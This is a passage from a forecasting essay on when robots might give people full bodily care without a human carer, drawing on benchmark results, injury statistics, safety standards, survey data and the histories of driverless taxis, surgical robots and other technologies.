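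Benchmarks should score recovery from failure separately. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a robot making pour-over coffee sometimes fumbled the filter. At one step, simply trying again worked in 14 of 100 cases, while a small added network that took account of the failure succeeded in 94. At another step, the figures were 8 and 82. If a dressing or washing study reported a similar improvement in recovery with people, that would be a stronger reason to bring the M4 date forward than a higher first-attempt success rate.

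The best measures of general ability are the full-success rate on BEHAVIOR's original 50 tasks, from the private test where possible, and results such as Figure's from unfamiliar real homes. If those stall, M4 is very unlikely to be close. If they keep rising while the lowered-arm score stays near 40%, the remaining obstacle is contact with people, and further gains on chores should hardly change the forecast date.

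## How reliable a care robot must be

Benchmarks measure the share of attempts that succeed. Someone who depends on a robot cares more about how many attempts fail in a year and how many of those failures hurt them. A 99% success rate would be excellent on any of the benchmarks above but poor for a care robot.

### Failures in a year

Suppose a person needs ten assisted operations a day, or 3,650 a year, each a complete piece of care such as a trip to the toilet, a wash or a meal. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time fails about 37 times a year, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails about four times. The M4 criterion allows three call-outs in 90 days, or one per 300 operations.

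Each operation has many steps. If getting someone onto the toilet takes ten steps and the robot succeeds at each 99% of the time, it completes all ten about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). At ten such operations a day, about one would fail each day on average. To stay within the M4 limit without retrying any steps, the robot could fail at no more than one step in 3,000.

Second attempts help a great deal, though. Suppose the robot's first attempt fails 10% of the time, and two-thirds of those failures are bad luck that a few more tries will fix. The other third have a lasting cause that retrying won't fix, such as a shoulder too stiff for the planned angle. Retrying then cuts the failure rate to about 3.3%. If a remote worker can solve nine in ten of the remaining cases by choosing a different action, such as starting with the other arm, about one operation in 300 still needs a visit. So a robot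 that fails one first attempt in ten could just meet the M4 limit, provided it recovers well and recognises when it is stuck.

Injuries don't shrink in the same way. Roughly,

injuries per year = 3,650 × f × h

where f is the share of first attempts that fail and h is the share of failures that injure someone. The robot in this example has 365 failed first attempts a year. If one in 1,000 injures the person, that is an injury about every three years. If one in 100 does, it is an injury every 100 days. Retrying doesn't lower h, and each retry is another chance to do damage. The formula is also optimistic, because a robot can complete a wash and still tear the skin.

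A fault that is harmless with a carer nearby can kill someone who is alone. HSE's *Risks to Service users known to self-hoist and transfer* (2010), an alert from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes the death of a person who lived alone and used a ceiling hoist without a carer. The hoist failed during a transfer, the emergency lowering device also failed, and the person had no way to call for help. The manufacturer had intended that model for use with a carer present. The British hoist standard already required an emergency lowering device, and a means of calling for help where a disabled person living alone uses a fixed hoist. A care robot would need at least both safeguards, on a separate power supply.

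### What a harmless trial can prove

If each trial carries a chance p of harm, the chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that gives such a run at least a 5% chance is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications after new kinds of operation, and advised using it when there are more than 30 cases.

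Even if none of the 264 sleeve trials by Hao and colleagues hurt anybody, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate would be 1.1%, or about one injury in 90 attempts. At that rate, someone whose robot put on or took off four sleeves a day would suffer about 16 injuries a year.

Feeding has a similar problem. Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee of Cornell University recently presented a study in which a feeding robot spent a month in a home, according to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026). If the robot served three full meals a day, it gave about 3,600 mouthfuls. A month without choking would still be consistent with a rate of one choking incident in 1,200 mouthfuls, or one every ten days.

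To show that a robot harms someone less than once in 10,000 operations, its makers need about 30,000 trials without harm. At the dressing study's pace of 24 attempts per session, that would take 1,250 laboratory sessions. Thirty-three homes would produce nearly 30,000 operations in 90 days. Evidence about rare harm will therefore have to come mostly from homes, initially with a carer standing by. The carer will prevent some injuries, so evaluators should also count how often the carer steps in. Because near misses are more common than injuries, counting them would also identify a dangerous robot sooner.

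The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent. Repeated trials on a few people are not independent. If one person in ten had a shoulder that the robot tended to hurt, a group of 12 volunteers would have a 28% chance of including no such person, however often the robot dressed them.

Software updates are another difficulty because, strictly speaking, each new policy starts again from zero trials. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* for using prior information when no events have occurred. A developer might count 20,000 harmless operations by the previous version as 5,000 by the new one. The size of the discount is a judgement, and a regulator would probably choose a larger one than the developer.

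### How often people get hurt in human care

The M4 criterion requires a robot to cause serious injuries no more often than trained carers do. Nobody knows the carers' rate well, because most home care happens without a witness.

Doran, Hirdes and colleagues (2013), in *Adverse events among Ontario home care clients*, used hospital and emergency records to study 387,885 people who received publicly funded home care in 2009. About 5% went to hospital or an emergency department because of a fall, and 4.3% because of another injury. Clients stayed in the programme for less than five months on average, so this works out to about one such fall per eight years of care, and one injury of either kind per four or five years.

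Those numbers include falls that happened when no carer was in the house. In hospitals, at least, most injurious falls happen when nobody is helping the patient. This was true of 106 of the 117 falls examined in *Identifying protective and risk factors for injurious falls*, and 51 involved toileting. A robot that was always there to help someone to the toilet might prevent many such falls, and so reduce injuries overall even if it handled people less well than a carer does. The M4 criterion leaves out this benefit because it counts only injuries the system causes, but the benefit would matter to families choosing between a robot and leaving someone alone for long hours.

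A Japanese survey fits the criterion better. In Morioka and Kashiwagi's *Adverse Events in Home-Care Nursing Agencies and Related Factors* (2021), 400 agencies reported 36 falls during nurses' visits over three months. The typical agency had about 54 patients, which suggests one fall per 150 patients a year. If a nurse is there for an hour or two a week and a robot gives three hours of care a day, the same risk per hour would mean a fall about every ten years. The fall rate behind this estimate is very rough and probably too low, since only 5.8% of agencies replied and they were reporting on themselves. If one in ten of those falls caused a serious injury, the human rate to beat would be about one serious injury in 100 years of care.

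By the rule of three, showing that a robot is at least that safe takes about 300 years of care without a serious injury, or about 470 years with one. A 90-day trial in 50 homes provides about 12 years. Service records from 500 customers' homes, which the criterion also accepts, would reach 300 years in about seven months. Proof that a robot is safe enough will therefore probably come a year or more after it becomes so.

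#### Which tasks go wrong

*Reported Incidents Involving Non-medical Care Workers and Nursery Teachers in Hospitals* analysed 95 incidents in which patients were harmed or put at risk in Japanese hospitals. Half happened while staff were repositioning or lifting the patient, 18% during toileting, 14% during washing and 8% at meals. Robots are improving at these tasks in almost the reverse order. The counts don't account for the time staff spend on each task, so they can't show which is most dangerous per minute.

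Hoists reduce the strain of lifting, but people still fall from them. According to a safety alert from NHS England, the UK's medical device regulator had received 78 reports of falls from hoists, including three deaths and nine severe injuries. In one case a patient fell from the sling, broke both ankles and later died. A member of staff had been hoisting them alone, against procedure. A robot that fits slings would do the same job alone every day, though it could check every strap each time.

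Skin tears are much more common. In these wounds, fragile skin separates from the tissue below, often after rubbing or a knock. The international definition has listed patient handling as a cause since 2025, according to *Risk factors for skin tears in the older adults*. El Genedy-Kalyoncu, Völzer and Kottner (2025), in *Development of a multivariable prognostic prediction model for skin tears*, found that 19 of 101 nursing-home residents developed a new skin tear within 12 weeks. In an Ontario study summarised in *Development and Validation of the Content of a Mobile Digital Board-Game Application*, 18.9% of 380 care-home residents developed one within four weeks.

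That makes skin tears the most useful injury for a trial to measure. Among 50 people as frail as the nursing-home residents, about nine would get a new tear in 12 weeks under human care. If a robot doubled that rate, the trial would probably show it, but the same trial would be far too small to compare broken hips.

Scalds are rare, and a robot should be better than people at preventing them. NHS England (2026) provisionally counted two patients scalded by hot water in the year to March 2026, though the count includes only incidents that healthcare providers reported. *Preventable Burns from Domestic Tap Water* describes 23 cases over four years, including a person whose carers hoisted them into a hot bath and two who couldn't feel the heat because of paralysis or nerve damage. A thermometer and a valve that shuts off hot water would prevent nearly all such scalds without requiring any dexterity.

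Care also injures carers. *National Estimates of Home Care Workers Nonfatal Emergency Department–Treated Injuries*, by Derk, Hendricks and Hartley, reports that US home care workers had 176 injuries needing emergency treatment per 10,000 full-time workers a year. Overexertion, such as from lifting a client, caused 42% of them. A lifting robot would spare carers the lifting injuries whether or not it met M4.

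### Standards and approval

The main safety standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2014. It applies to "personal care robots", a misleading term that covers household helpers, wearable supports and machines that people ride on, none of which has to wash or dress anyone.

A revision of ISO's safety standard for service robots was awaiting final approval in June 2026. It sets requirements for physical contact between robots and people but excludes medical uses, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. The draft that ISO circulated in 2024 also had no requirements for transporting people with service robots, according to the scope published in ISO's *Robotics* (2024). A certifier could read that as leaving out carrying someone from a bed to a chair.

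Existing limits on contact force were written for factory robots. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 lists the maximum force and pressure that a robot may apply to different parts of a worker's body. According to the trade publication The Robot Report, it became part of the industrial robot standard in the 2025 revision. For steady contact with the upper arm, it allows about 150 newtons, more than eight times the force at which Hao and colleagues ended a dressing attempt.

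The factory limits are a poor fit for care because their pressure values come from tests of when healthy adults began to feel pain. Fragile skin can tear well below that point, and a light load that lasts for hours can cause a pressure sore. Some people who need care can't feel pain in the affected limb. Until someone measures safe forces for old and damaged skin, developers can only choose cautious limits of their own.

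Whether a care robot needs approval as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. In the European Union and the UK, the legal definition of a medical device includes products meant to compensate for a disability, and hoists are regulated as medical devices. A company would not need medical approval to sell a household robot for folding laundry, but it probably would to advertise the same robot for lifting disabled people. This could tempt companies to sell general robots and leave families to try using them for bodily care at their own risk.

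In Robohub's *Eldercare robots* (2012), the roboticist Travis Deyle blamed burdensome regulation for the end of Johnson & Johnson's stair-climbing wheelchair. He also guessed that safety certification might use up half of a proposed $700,000 budget for developing a care robot.

Robots that have to balance face a longer wait for a safety standard that covers homes. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026, but it covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting. If that schedule holds, the workplace standard will appear in mid-2028, and any equivalent for homes would presumably come later. AIREC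 and other robots on stable wheeled bases avoid this delay, which is another reason to expect the first robots that lift people to have wheels.

Safety research also has gaps. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity, standards or ethics. A hacked care robot is more dangerous than a hacked vacuum cleaner because it could be holding someone over a bath. The International Federation of Robotics lists safety standards, high costs and a weak business case among the things holding back humanoids, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

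None of this prevents an M4 trial, because researchers can test an unapproved robot on volunteers with an ethics committee's permission. But the 300 years of care needed to show that the robot is safe would be much easier to collect from paying customers, and companies can't have many customers until regulators accept the robot. Companies will probably build the record gradually, with early customers keeping a carer in the room and the company reducing supervision as the record grows. That takes years, which is a reason to expect M4 later than the first impressive demonstrations would suggest.

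### What people think of robot care

In September 2026 researchers at Kyung Hee University in South Korea surveyed 104 people aged 65 and over living in the community. According to The Korea Daily, 41.3% expected robots to be difficult to use, 31.7% worried about robots touching their bodies, and 29.8% feared that fewer people would visit. They most wanted robots to check on their safety while they used the bathroom or bathed. In a separate survey, 115 nursing-home workers most wanted help with lifting and moving people, so the staff wanted more hands-on help from robots than the older people did.

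Robohub reported in 2012 that older people in a Georgia Tech study wanted robots to do household chores but not to help them dress or bathe. In European studies, people also resisted the idea of a robot looking after them, but the resistance disappeared when the alternative was moving into a care home. A survey that asks whether people would like a robot to wash them, without naming the alternative, will therefore probably understate how many would accept it.

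The answers may also depend on who needs help, and most people in surveys like the Korean one can still wash themselves. The HSE issued its alert because some disabled people already choose a machine over a carer. It tells care providers how to assess the risks when someone asks for a hoist to use alone, as some do to keep their independence. Others refuse equipment that would protect both them and their carers. Derk and colleagues note that home care clients may fear lifting devices will be unsafe or uncomfortable.

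Reluctance should hardly affect the date of M4, since a trial needs only 50 willing households. People with dementia are the exception, because M4 requires at least 15 of them, and the surveys can't show how often they would refuse a robot's help. Reluctance could delay M5 much more, particularly where families can still find a human carer.

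## Choosing reference classes

Trials and benchmarks show what care robots could do by late 2026, but they reveal little about how long the remaining steps will take. A forecaster can estimate that from a reference class, a set of past cases in which other technologies went through similar steps.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used to tell a story about why reference classes help. He joined a team writing a school textbook in Israel, and its members expected to finish in about two years. One of them then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

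For care robots, a forecaster chooses the technologies before looking up any dates, then dates three events for each:

- The first credible demonstration: a machine did the central task in realistic conditions, and no person did part of it.
- The first unsupervised service: it did the task for ordinary users with nobody on the spot, which corresponds to M4.
- Wide use: at least one in ten of the people or firms that could use it did so, which corresponds to M5.

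| Technology | First credible demonstration | First unsupervised service | Wide use | Years from demonstration to unsupervised service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis | 2007 | 2019 | Not yet | 12 |
| Robot vacuum cleaners | 1996 | 2001 | About 2020 | 5 |
| Surgical robots | 1992 | Not yet | Only with a surgeon in charge | 34 so far |
| Warehouse picking | 2015 | About 2020 | Not yet | About 5 |
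| Lifting devices in Japanese care homes | About 2008 | Not yet | Not yet | 18 so far |
| Chatbots | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2 |
| AI that writes software | 2021 | About 2025 | About 2025 | About 4 |

Several of these dates depend on judgement. For example, the gap for driverless taxis grows from 12 years to 32 if it is measured from an earlier demonstration.

### Driverless cars

In 1987 Brooks attended a talk that showed a vehicle driving itself on a freeway near Munich. The German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had fitted a Mercedes van with cameras and computers, and by that year it could reach 96 kilometres an hour. His team ran its first tests on roads without traffic. In 1995 one of his later cars drove itself for 95% of a 1,758-kilometre trip from Munich to Odense, Denmark, and back.

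A self-driving car that sounded nearly finished averaged only about 9 kilometres before it needed a reset, or about five minutes at motorway speed. The first driverless taxi service was still 24 years away. Robots that now succeed in nine out of ten attempts to put a sleeve on a person's arm could be at a similar stage.

The American defence research agency DARPA then ran a series of races. In 2004 every entrant failed within a few miles, according to the Computer History Museum, but a year later several vehicles crossed a stretch of the Mojave desert. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Racing Wins $2M DARPA Urban Challenge* describes how the 2007 Urban Challenge put 11 driverless vehicles on a course of suburban streets. They had to merge, park and cross junctions among cars with human drivers. Six finished, and the winner took just over four hours, according to DARPA.

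Extrapolating from those three years would have suggested driverless taxis by about 2010. In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode through Austin in a small Google car with a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Google's project became the company Waymo, which began carrying a few hundred invited customers near Phoenix without safety drivers in summer 2019, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). Waymo opened the service to the public on 8 October 2020 (Waymo, 2020). The table uses 2019 because the M4 trial, with 50 homes, is closer in scale to the invited rides than to the public service.

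By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Americans make several billion trips a week, so Waymo provides roughly one in 10,000, and wide use is still a long way off.

#### Back off the freeway

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025. It suspended them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and gradually resumed them from late July. On 5 November three cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

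On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them. So 39 years after Dickmanns's van, the leading driverless service carried no passengers on freeways.

A freeway is the easiest road for demonstrating a self-driving car, because everyone travels in the same direction and nobody walks across. Self-driving cars had trouble with situations that demonstrations leave out. A care robot would also face such situations, such as a new bandage or a catheter tube that wasn't there yesterday.

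#### How far the comparison holds

Driverless cars resemble bodily care in the ways that probably matter most to the gap. In both, mistakes can kill, no two settings are the same, regulators can withdraw permission, and the business makes money only once no human has to be present.

Care companies might also build up a safety record the way Waymo did. An independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Deaths are much rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles on American roads. By the rule of three, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars have a lower death rate. Waymo passed that distance in 2026, nearly six years after it opened to the public. Regulators therefore let the service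 grow before anyone could have shown that it caused fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, and they might also let the use of a care robot grow if it had a good record on skin tears and bruises.

Public tolerance could work against this. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand.

The largest difference between care and driving is that care requires physical contact, which should make the gap longer for care. But a care robot can do most of its work slowly and endangers one person who has agreed to its help, while a car at freeway speed has about a second to react and endangers strangers. Brooks also notes that Waymo raised $5.6 billion to expand into new cities, and nobody has spent anything close to that on care.

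### Homes, hospitals and warehouses

#### Robot vacuum cleaners

Electrolux showed a robot vacuum cleaner in 1996 and began selling one in 2001. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, followed with the Roomba in 2002, and by about 2020 roughly one American home in ten had a robot vacuum. These machines work alone in homes that nobody prepared for them, so the variety of homes doesn't have to delay a robot by decades.

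Early Roombas mostly ignored that variety, bouncing off furniture and wandering until they had covered most of the floor. Developing robots that could track their own location took much longer. In 1985 Brooks and two French researchers independently published the central idea, that a robot can correct its map when it recognises a place it has already visited. Brooks writes in *Deployment at scale takes decades* that this idea took thirty years to start being practical. The first Roomba to map a home with a camera went on sale in 2015.

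The washing capsule is the closest equivalent in care, but most bodily care has no such shortcut. A robot vacuum also costs only a few hundred dollars, needs no approval as a medical device, and harms nobody when it gets stuck. Its five-year gap is best treated as a minimum for home care robots.

#### Surgical robots

Surgery resembles bodily care more closely, since both involve contact with a person's body, a risk of injury and regulation. In 1992 a robot called Robodoc cut the cavity for a hip implant in a patient's thigh bone, following a computer plan while a surgeon stood by. American regulators cleared the da Vinci system in 2000, and hospitals now use it for more than two million operations a year, but a surgeon controls its movements from a console. In 2025 a robot at Johns Hopkins University clipped and cut the vessels around eight pig gallbladders without a human steering it, but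 no hospital seems to offer operations without a surgeon.

A forecaster shouldn't apply the 34-year gap directly to home care, where companies have a much stronger reason to remove the human. The carer's time is most of the cost of home care, whereas a hospital would save little by removing the surgeon, who also decides what to do when something unexpected appears.

Surgical robots have been a commercial success for 25 years with a human at the controls, which is still a reason to doubt that teleoperation will be a brief stage on the way to autonomy.

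#### Warehouse picking

In 2015 Amazon ran a contest for robots that take goods off shelves. The winning team, from Berlin, picked 10 of 12 items in 20 minutes. By about 2020 a warehouse near Berlin was using a robot to pick real orders. In 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch. It could handle about three-quarters of the types of item in Amazon's warehouse, and people handled the rest.

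Warehouse picking involves soft bags, hidden objects and contact forces, so it has more in common with care than vacuuming does. But dropping a shampoo bottle does little harm, and staff are always nearby. A robot that leaves a quarter of the items to people is useful in a warehouse, though it would fail M4, whose date depends on the hardest task.

### Japan's subsidised care devices

Stanford University (2026) sorts the robots in Japanese nursing homes into three groups: aids for lifting residents, devices that help residents move, use the toilet or bathe, and monitoring and communication systems. In a 2017 survey of about 860 homes, 7.7% had lifting aids, 5.3% had mobility devices and 2.8% had communication robots, according to the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021).

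Price is only part of the explanation, because regional governments pay much of the cost. Chiba Prefecture, for example, covers three-quarters of the price of a care robot, up to ¥1 million for each lifting or bathing device and ¥300,000 for most others. A home buying a ¥1.2 million bathing machine therefore pays ¥300,000.

In a survey from autumn 2025, 18.6% of care providers in Fukuoka Prefecture used care robots, another 8.9% had partly introduced them, and 58.2% had none. Only 16.9% of providers replied, and those with robots may have been more likely to do so. The figures can't show a trend since 2017 because the earlier survey covered only nursing homes.

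Monitoring sensors have spread much further than lifting aids. Sinolytics' *Robots and the future of elderly care* reports that 63% of nursing homes had them by 2022. This is probably because a bed sensor works while the carer is elsewhere and saves trips down the corridor at night, whereas a lifting aid saves hardly any of the carer's time.

The staffing data fit this explanation. Nursing homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff than homes without, but better-run homes may have both bought more robots and hired more people. To test whether robots caused the difference, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, used regional differences in robot subsidies. A subsidy should affect a home's staffing only through the robots it pays for, so a link between subsidies and staffing suggests that robots changed staffing. They found that robots increased employment,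 mainly of carers and nurses on flexible contracts, and made staff easier to keep.

These devices help little in dating M4, because a carer operates every one of them. They are more useful for M5, because they show that a subsidy covering three-quarters of the price doesn't make a machine common if it saves no staff time. A robot that met M4 would save a lot of staff time, so it should spread faster than Japan's lifting aids have. But it would have to spread through private homes, which buy equipment one at a time and have no maintenance staff.

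### Abilities that arrived abruptly

Some abilities went from poor to excellent within a few years once developers applied large pretrained models to them. In 2021 the language model GPT-3 solved none of a set of 164 short programming problems, and Codex, a version trained further on code, solved 29% on the first attempt. By 2024 the best models solved more than 90%. The best score on a set of school competition math problems rose from about 7% in 2021 to 50% in 2022 and about 95% in 2024.

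A forecast based on a slow trend in the earlier results would have been badly wrong. Pretraining on human behaviour gave Figure's robots a similar jump in performance in unfamiliar homes.

Automating programming differs from automating bodily care in most respects. Programming had plenty of data, computers could check the answers, and users could throw away wrong ones. It also needed no factory and, at first, faced almost no regulation. Bodily care has none of these advantages, and the risk of harm is the hardest problem to overcome.

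Pretraining could bring the first full demonstration of bodily care much closer while shortening the period after it far less. Waymo's cars could carry a passenger alone in 2015, but the company spent four more years reducing rare failures before it offered driverless rides to a few hundred people. Better models would help with that stage too, but it also takes hours of real-world operation.

### Brooks's four time scales

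In August 2026 Brooks published an essay on why people misjudge how fast technologies arrive. He distinguishes four processes and thinks people mix up their speeds:

- Research: a new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
- Hype: an idea can go from obscurity to the sides of buses within months.
- Deployment at scale: software typically takes twenty years or more, and hardware takes longer.
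- Reshaping the economy: this takes more than fifty years of continuous large-scale use, as it did for electricity in homes and for container shipping.

His software example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Commercial versions were on sale 15 years later. A free version, Linux, appeared in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. His research example runs from the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943 to the neural networks that took over image labelling in 2012.

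Brooks also describes a "gold rush" that begins once a technique works in the laboratory, when major improvements arrive every six months or so. Household robots seem to be in that phase now. Because this pace covers only one phase, it doesn't show that the whole process is fast.

A reader objected that the cycles are getting shorter, so what took the car fifty years might now take ten. Brooks answered that people made the same "this time is different" mistake about every technology in his essay. That is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't settle whether the cycles have shortened.

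Brooks's own annual scorecard contains two cases that support the reader. The paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in June 2017, and Brooks dates the general acceptance of those models to 2023. In hardware, SpaceX launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times in the eight years to January 2018, and the total reached 582 by January 2026, growth of about 38% a year that he hadn't foreseen.

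Neither case closely matches care. Language models reached people through phones and computers they already owned, and Falcon 9 had one operator and only a few launch sites. The argument for shorter cycles is therefore good for software and for machines run by a few experts, but weak for machines that touch the public.

Most of Brooks's long time scales concern what happens after M4. A trial in 50 homes needs no mass production and no change in how families arrange care, so his estimate of twenty years or more for deployment applies to M5. For M4, his essay is mainly relevant to the research stage, and whether AI researchers could speed up that stage is a separate question.

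### How a reference class can mislead

#### Forgotten failures

People remember technologies that arrived more readily than those that did not. Several companies pursued Hyperloop, a plan to send passenger capsules through near-vacuum tubes, and Brooks notes that all of them have shut down. General Motors closed its driverless taxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, even though it had been running a service in San Francisco. At the 1939 World's Fair, General Motors had also promoted motorways that would steer the cars, but according to the Computer History Museum, nobody secured the agreement needed to build them.

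A table like the one above can contain the same error. Surgical robots have no second date, so their gap can't be calculated. Dropping them would leave only the technologies that reached both dates and make the typical gap look too short. The right treatment is to record the gap for surgical robots as longer than 34 years and keep some probability for "never".

The failure of smart roads is also a reason for some optimism about adapted homes. Smart roads were useless until a whole region had them, but one family can install a ceiling rail on its own.

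#### The starting date

The first unsupervised driverless car service came 32 years after the Munich van (1987), 24 years after the drive to Denmark (1995), 12 years after the Urban Challenge (2007) and 4 years after Steve Mahan's ride (2015). A sceptic will tend to count from 1987 and an optimist from 2015.

The time spans in the fast cases also depend on the chosen start date. Chatbots took two years counting from GPT-3 in 2020, but 56 years counting from ELIZA, a program that held simple typed conversations in 1966.

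A forecaster can avoid most of this by applying one definition to every case, including the one being forecast. The Munich van did part of the job on an easy road, and its nearest equivalent in care is RIBA-II, which lifted people with a carer's help in 2011. The Urban Challenge vehicles did nearly the whole job among other traffic. No care robot has reached that point, including AIREC with its wheelchair lift in 2026. Combining the short 12-year gap with the early 2011 start would imply that M4 happened in 2023.

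#### One vivid case

Driverless cars dominate these discussions because their history is well documented and many people have ridden in one. A forecaster can check how much each case matters by removing it from the table. Removing robot vacuums or warehouse picking changes very little. Without driverless taxis, the remaining physical technologies either took about five years or still haven't arrived. Any middle estimate therefore depends heavily on one technology, so a forecaster should keep the range wide.

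### A range of gaps

How serious a mistake's consequences are separates the short gaps from the long ones better than anything else in the table. The gap was two to five years for vacuum cleaners, warehouse picking, chatbots and software, where mistakes have minor consequences. It was 12 years for taxis and is at least 34 for surgery, where a mistake can injure someone. Bodily care clearly belongs with taxis and surgery.

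The range below runs from the day a robot first completes a whole morning's care on a volunteer without help, to M4:

- A 10% chance that the gap is shorter than 5 years. This would take something like Waymo's four years from Mahan's ride to its invited customers, plus time to run and audit the trial.
- An even chance that it is shorter than 12 years, as it was for driverless taxis.
- A 20% chance that it is longer than 30 years, or that M4 never happens.

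The middle figure depends on two adjustments roughly cancelling out. Contact with frail bodies should make care slower than driving, while stronger robot models and a trial of only 50 homes should make it faster. A forecaster who thinks the models matter more could reasonably use 8 years, and one who gives more weight to surgery could use 20.

We have much less evidence for the step from M4 to M5. Robot vacuums are the only physical machines in the table to reach wide use without supervision, which took about 19 years from their first sale. A care robot would cost far more and need more checks, but it would also be worth far more to a family, so 10 to 25 years is a sensible range.

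## What forecasters have predicted and how they have fared

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of M4, in which a robot does all of a person's bodily care without a human carer. The closest forecasts cover easier or vaguer versions of the job, with dates from 2026 to about 2050. Few have come due, and most of those predicted too early a date, including some by well-known sceptics.

### Expert surveys

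*The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 65 AI experts in the UK and Japan, conducted between September 2020 and June 2021. The experts estimated what percentage of the time people spend on each of 17 housework and care tasks could be automated in five years and in ten.

The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer alone, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Fifty-seven of the 65 experts changed at least one estimate, which brought their answers closer together, but agreement doesn't make a forecast accurate.

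On average, the experts thought that 24% of the time spent caring for an adult could be automated in five years and 35% in ten. They estimated 12% and 21% for physical childcare, the lowest figures for any task, and 33% and 47% for dish washing.

The five-year date fell between September 2025 and June 2026. Whether the adult-care estimate came true depends on what counts as automation. The researchers told the experts to include any use of AI technology, which covers reminders, fall sensors and the New Hampshire robot that prompts a man to eat. If a relative spends two hours a day on care, automating 24% of it would save about 29 minutes. Today's devices might save that much time when the person mainly needs watching and prompting, but nobody seems to have measured it. For hands-on care, the estimate was far too high, because apart from feeding arms, families can buy almost nothing that does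 such work without a carer.

Physical childcare is the closest of the 17 tasks to bodily care, and the experts agreed about it more than about any other task. Even 12% was probably too high, since no robot on sale washes, dresses or changes a child.

The low figures for care aren't purely technical judgements. The researchers asked only about technical feasibility, but most of the written explanations for low estimates were about privacy, child development or what society would accept. One expert thought most manual tasks could be automated in surroundings designed for them, which may be true, but M4 rules out rebuilding the home.

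Individual experts' average estimates of the share of time that could be automated in ten years ranged from 9% to 72%. Estimates also varied with background. Experts in corporate laboratories and start-ups averaged 35%, compared with 40% for academics and 42% for people on the business side. British experts averaged 42% and Japanese experts 36%, although Japan has more experience with care robots. Lehdonvirta and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts, so these gaps may not hold among AI experts generally.

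In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker. The median answer was a little under six years, or about 2022. Robots can now fold laundry well in strangers' homes, but Physical Intelligence's robots took between five and twenty times as long as a person, so the forecast was at least four years too early.

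#### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts who forecast AI progress. One of its questions described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, but they are slower than most people and need a consistent environment and occasional human guidance.

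Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of the survey, argued that even the slow scenario was very optimistic and that using it as the slowest option could push people's answers towards faster progress. Bouchard put the chance of reaching its capabilities by 2030 well below one in 1,000. For household robots, that now looks much too pessimistic. Figure's robot can load plates, bowls and glasses, and another robot has made pour-over coffee in a laboratory. But the scenario covers many other abilities. Bouchard's worry about the options is also still reasonable, because experts who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no way to record that view.

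The other dispute was about what the experts had been asked. LEAP's report originally said the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. The pseudonymous writer titotal pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030.

The two questions have different answers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise. The best estimate of the panel's vote is then

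0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36

so someone who believes 23% should answer 36%. Some panellists probably gave their own probability instead, and at least one admitted to misreading the question. The institute corrected the report. It defended asking about the panel's vote because it can check the result in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about how fast progress has been. That is a good reason to include such a question, but the 23% can't be read as a probability of rapid progress. The passage on household robots is also about crockery and coffee, so the survey says very little about M4.

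### Two roboticists

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and reviews it every New Year. He predicted that no robot would give older people physical help with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet, before 2028. He expected dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030 and hoped they would be by 2040.

Brooks's "no earlier than 2028" is a lower limit, so it could be consistent with 2029 or 2060. His wording also allows a carer to be present, so a robot could meet his prediction at M2 or M3, and M4 should come later.

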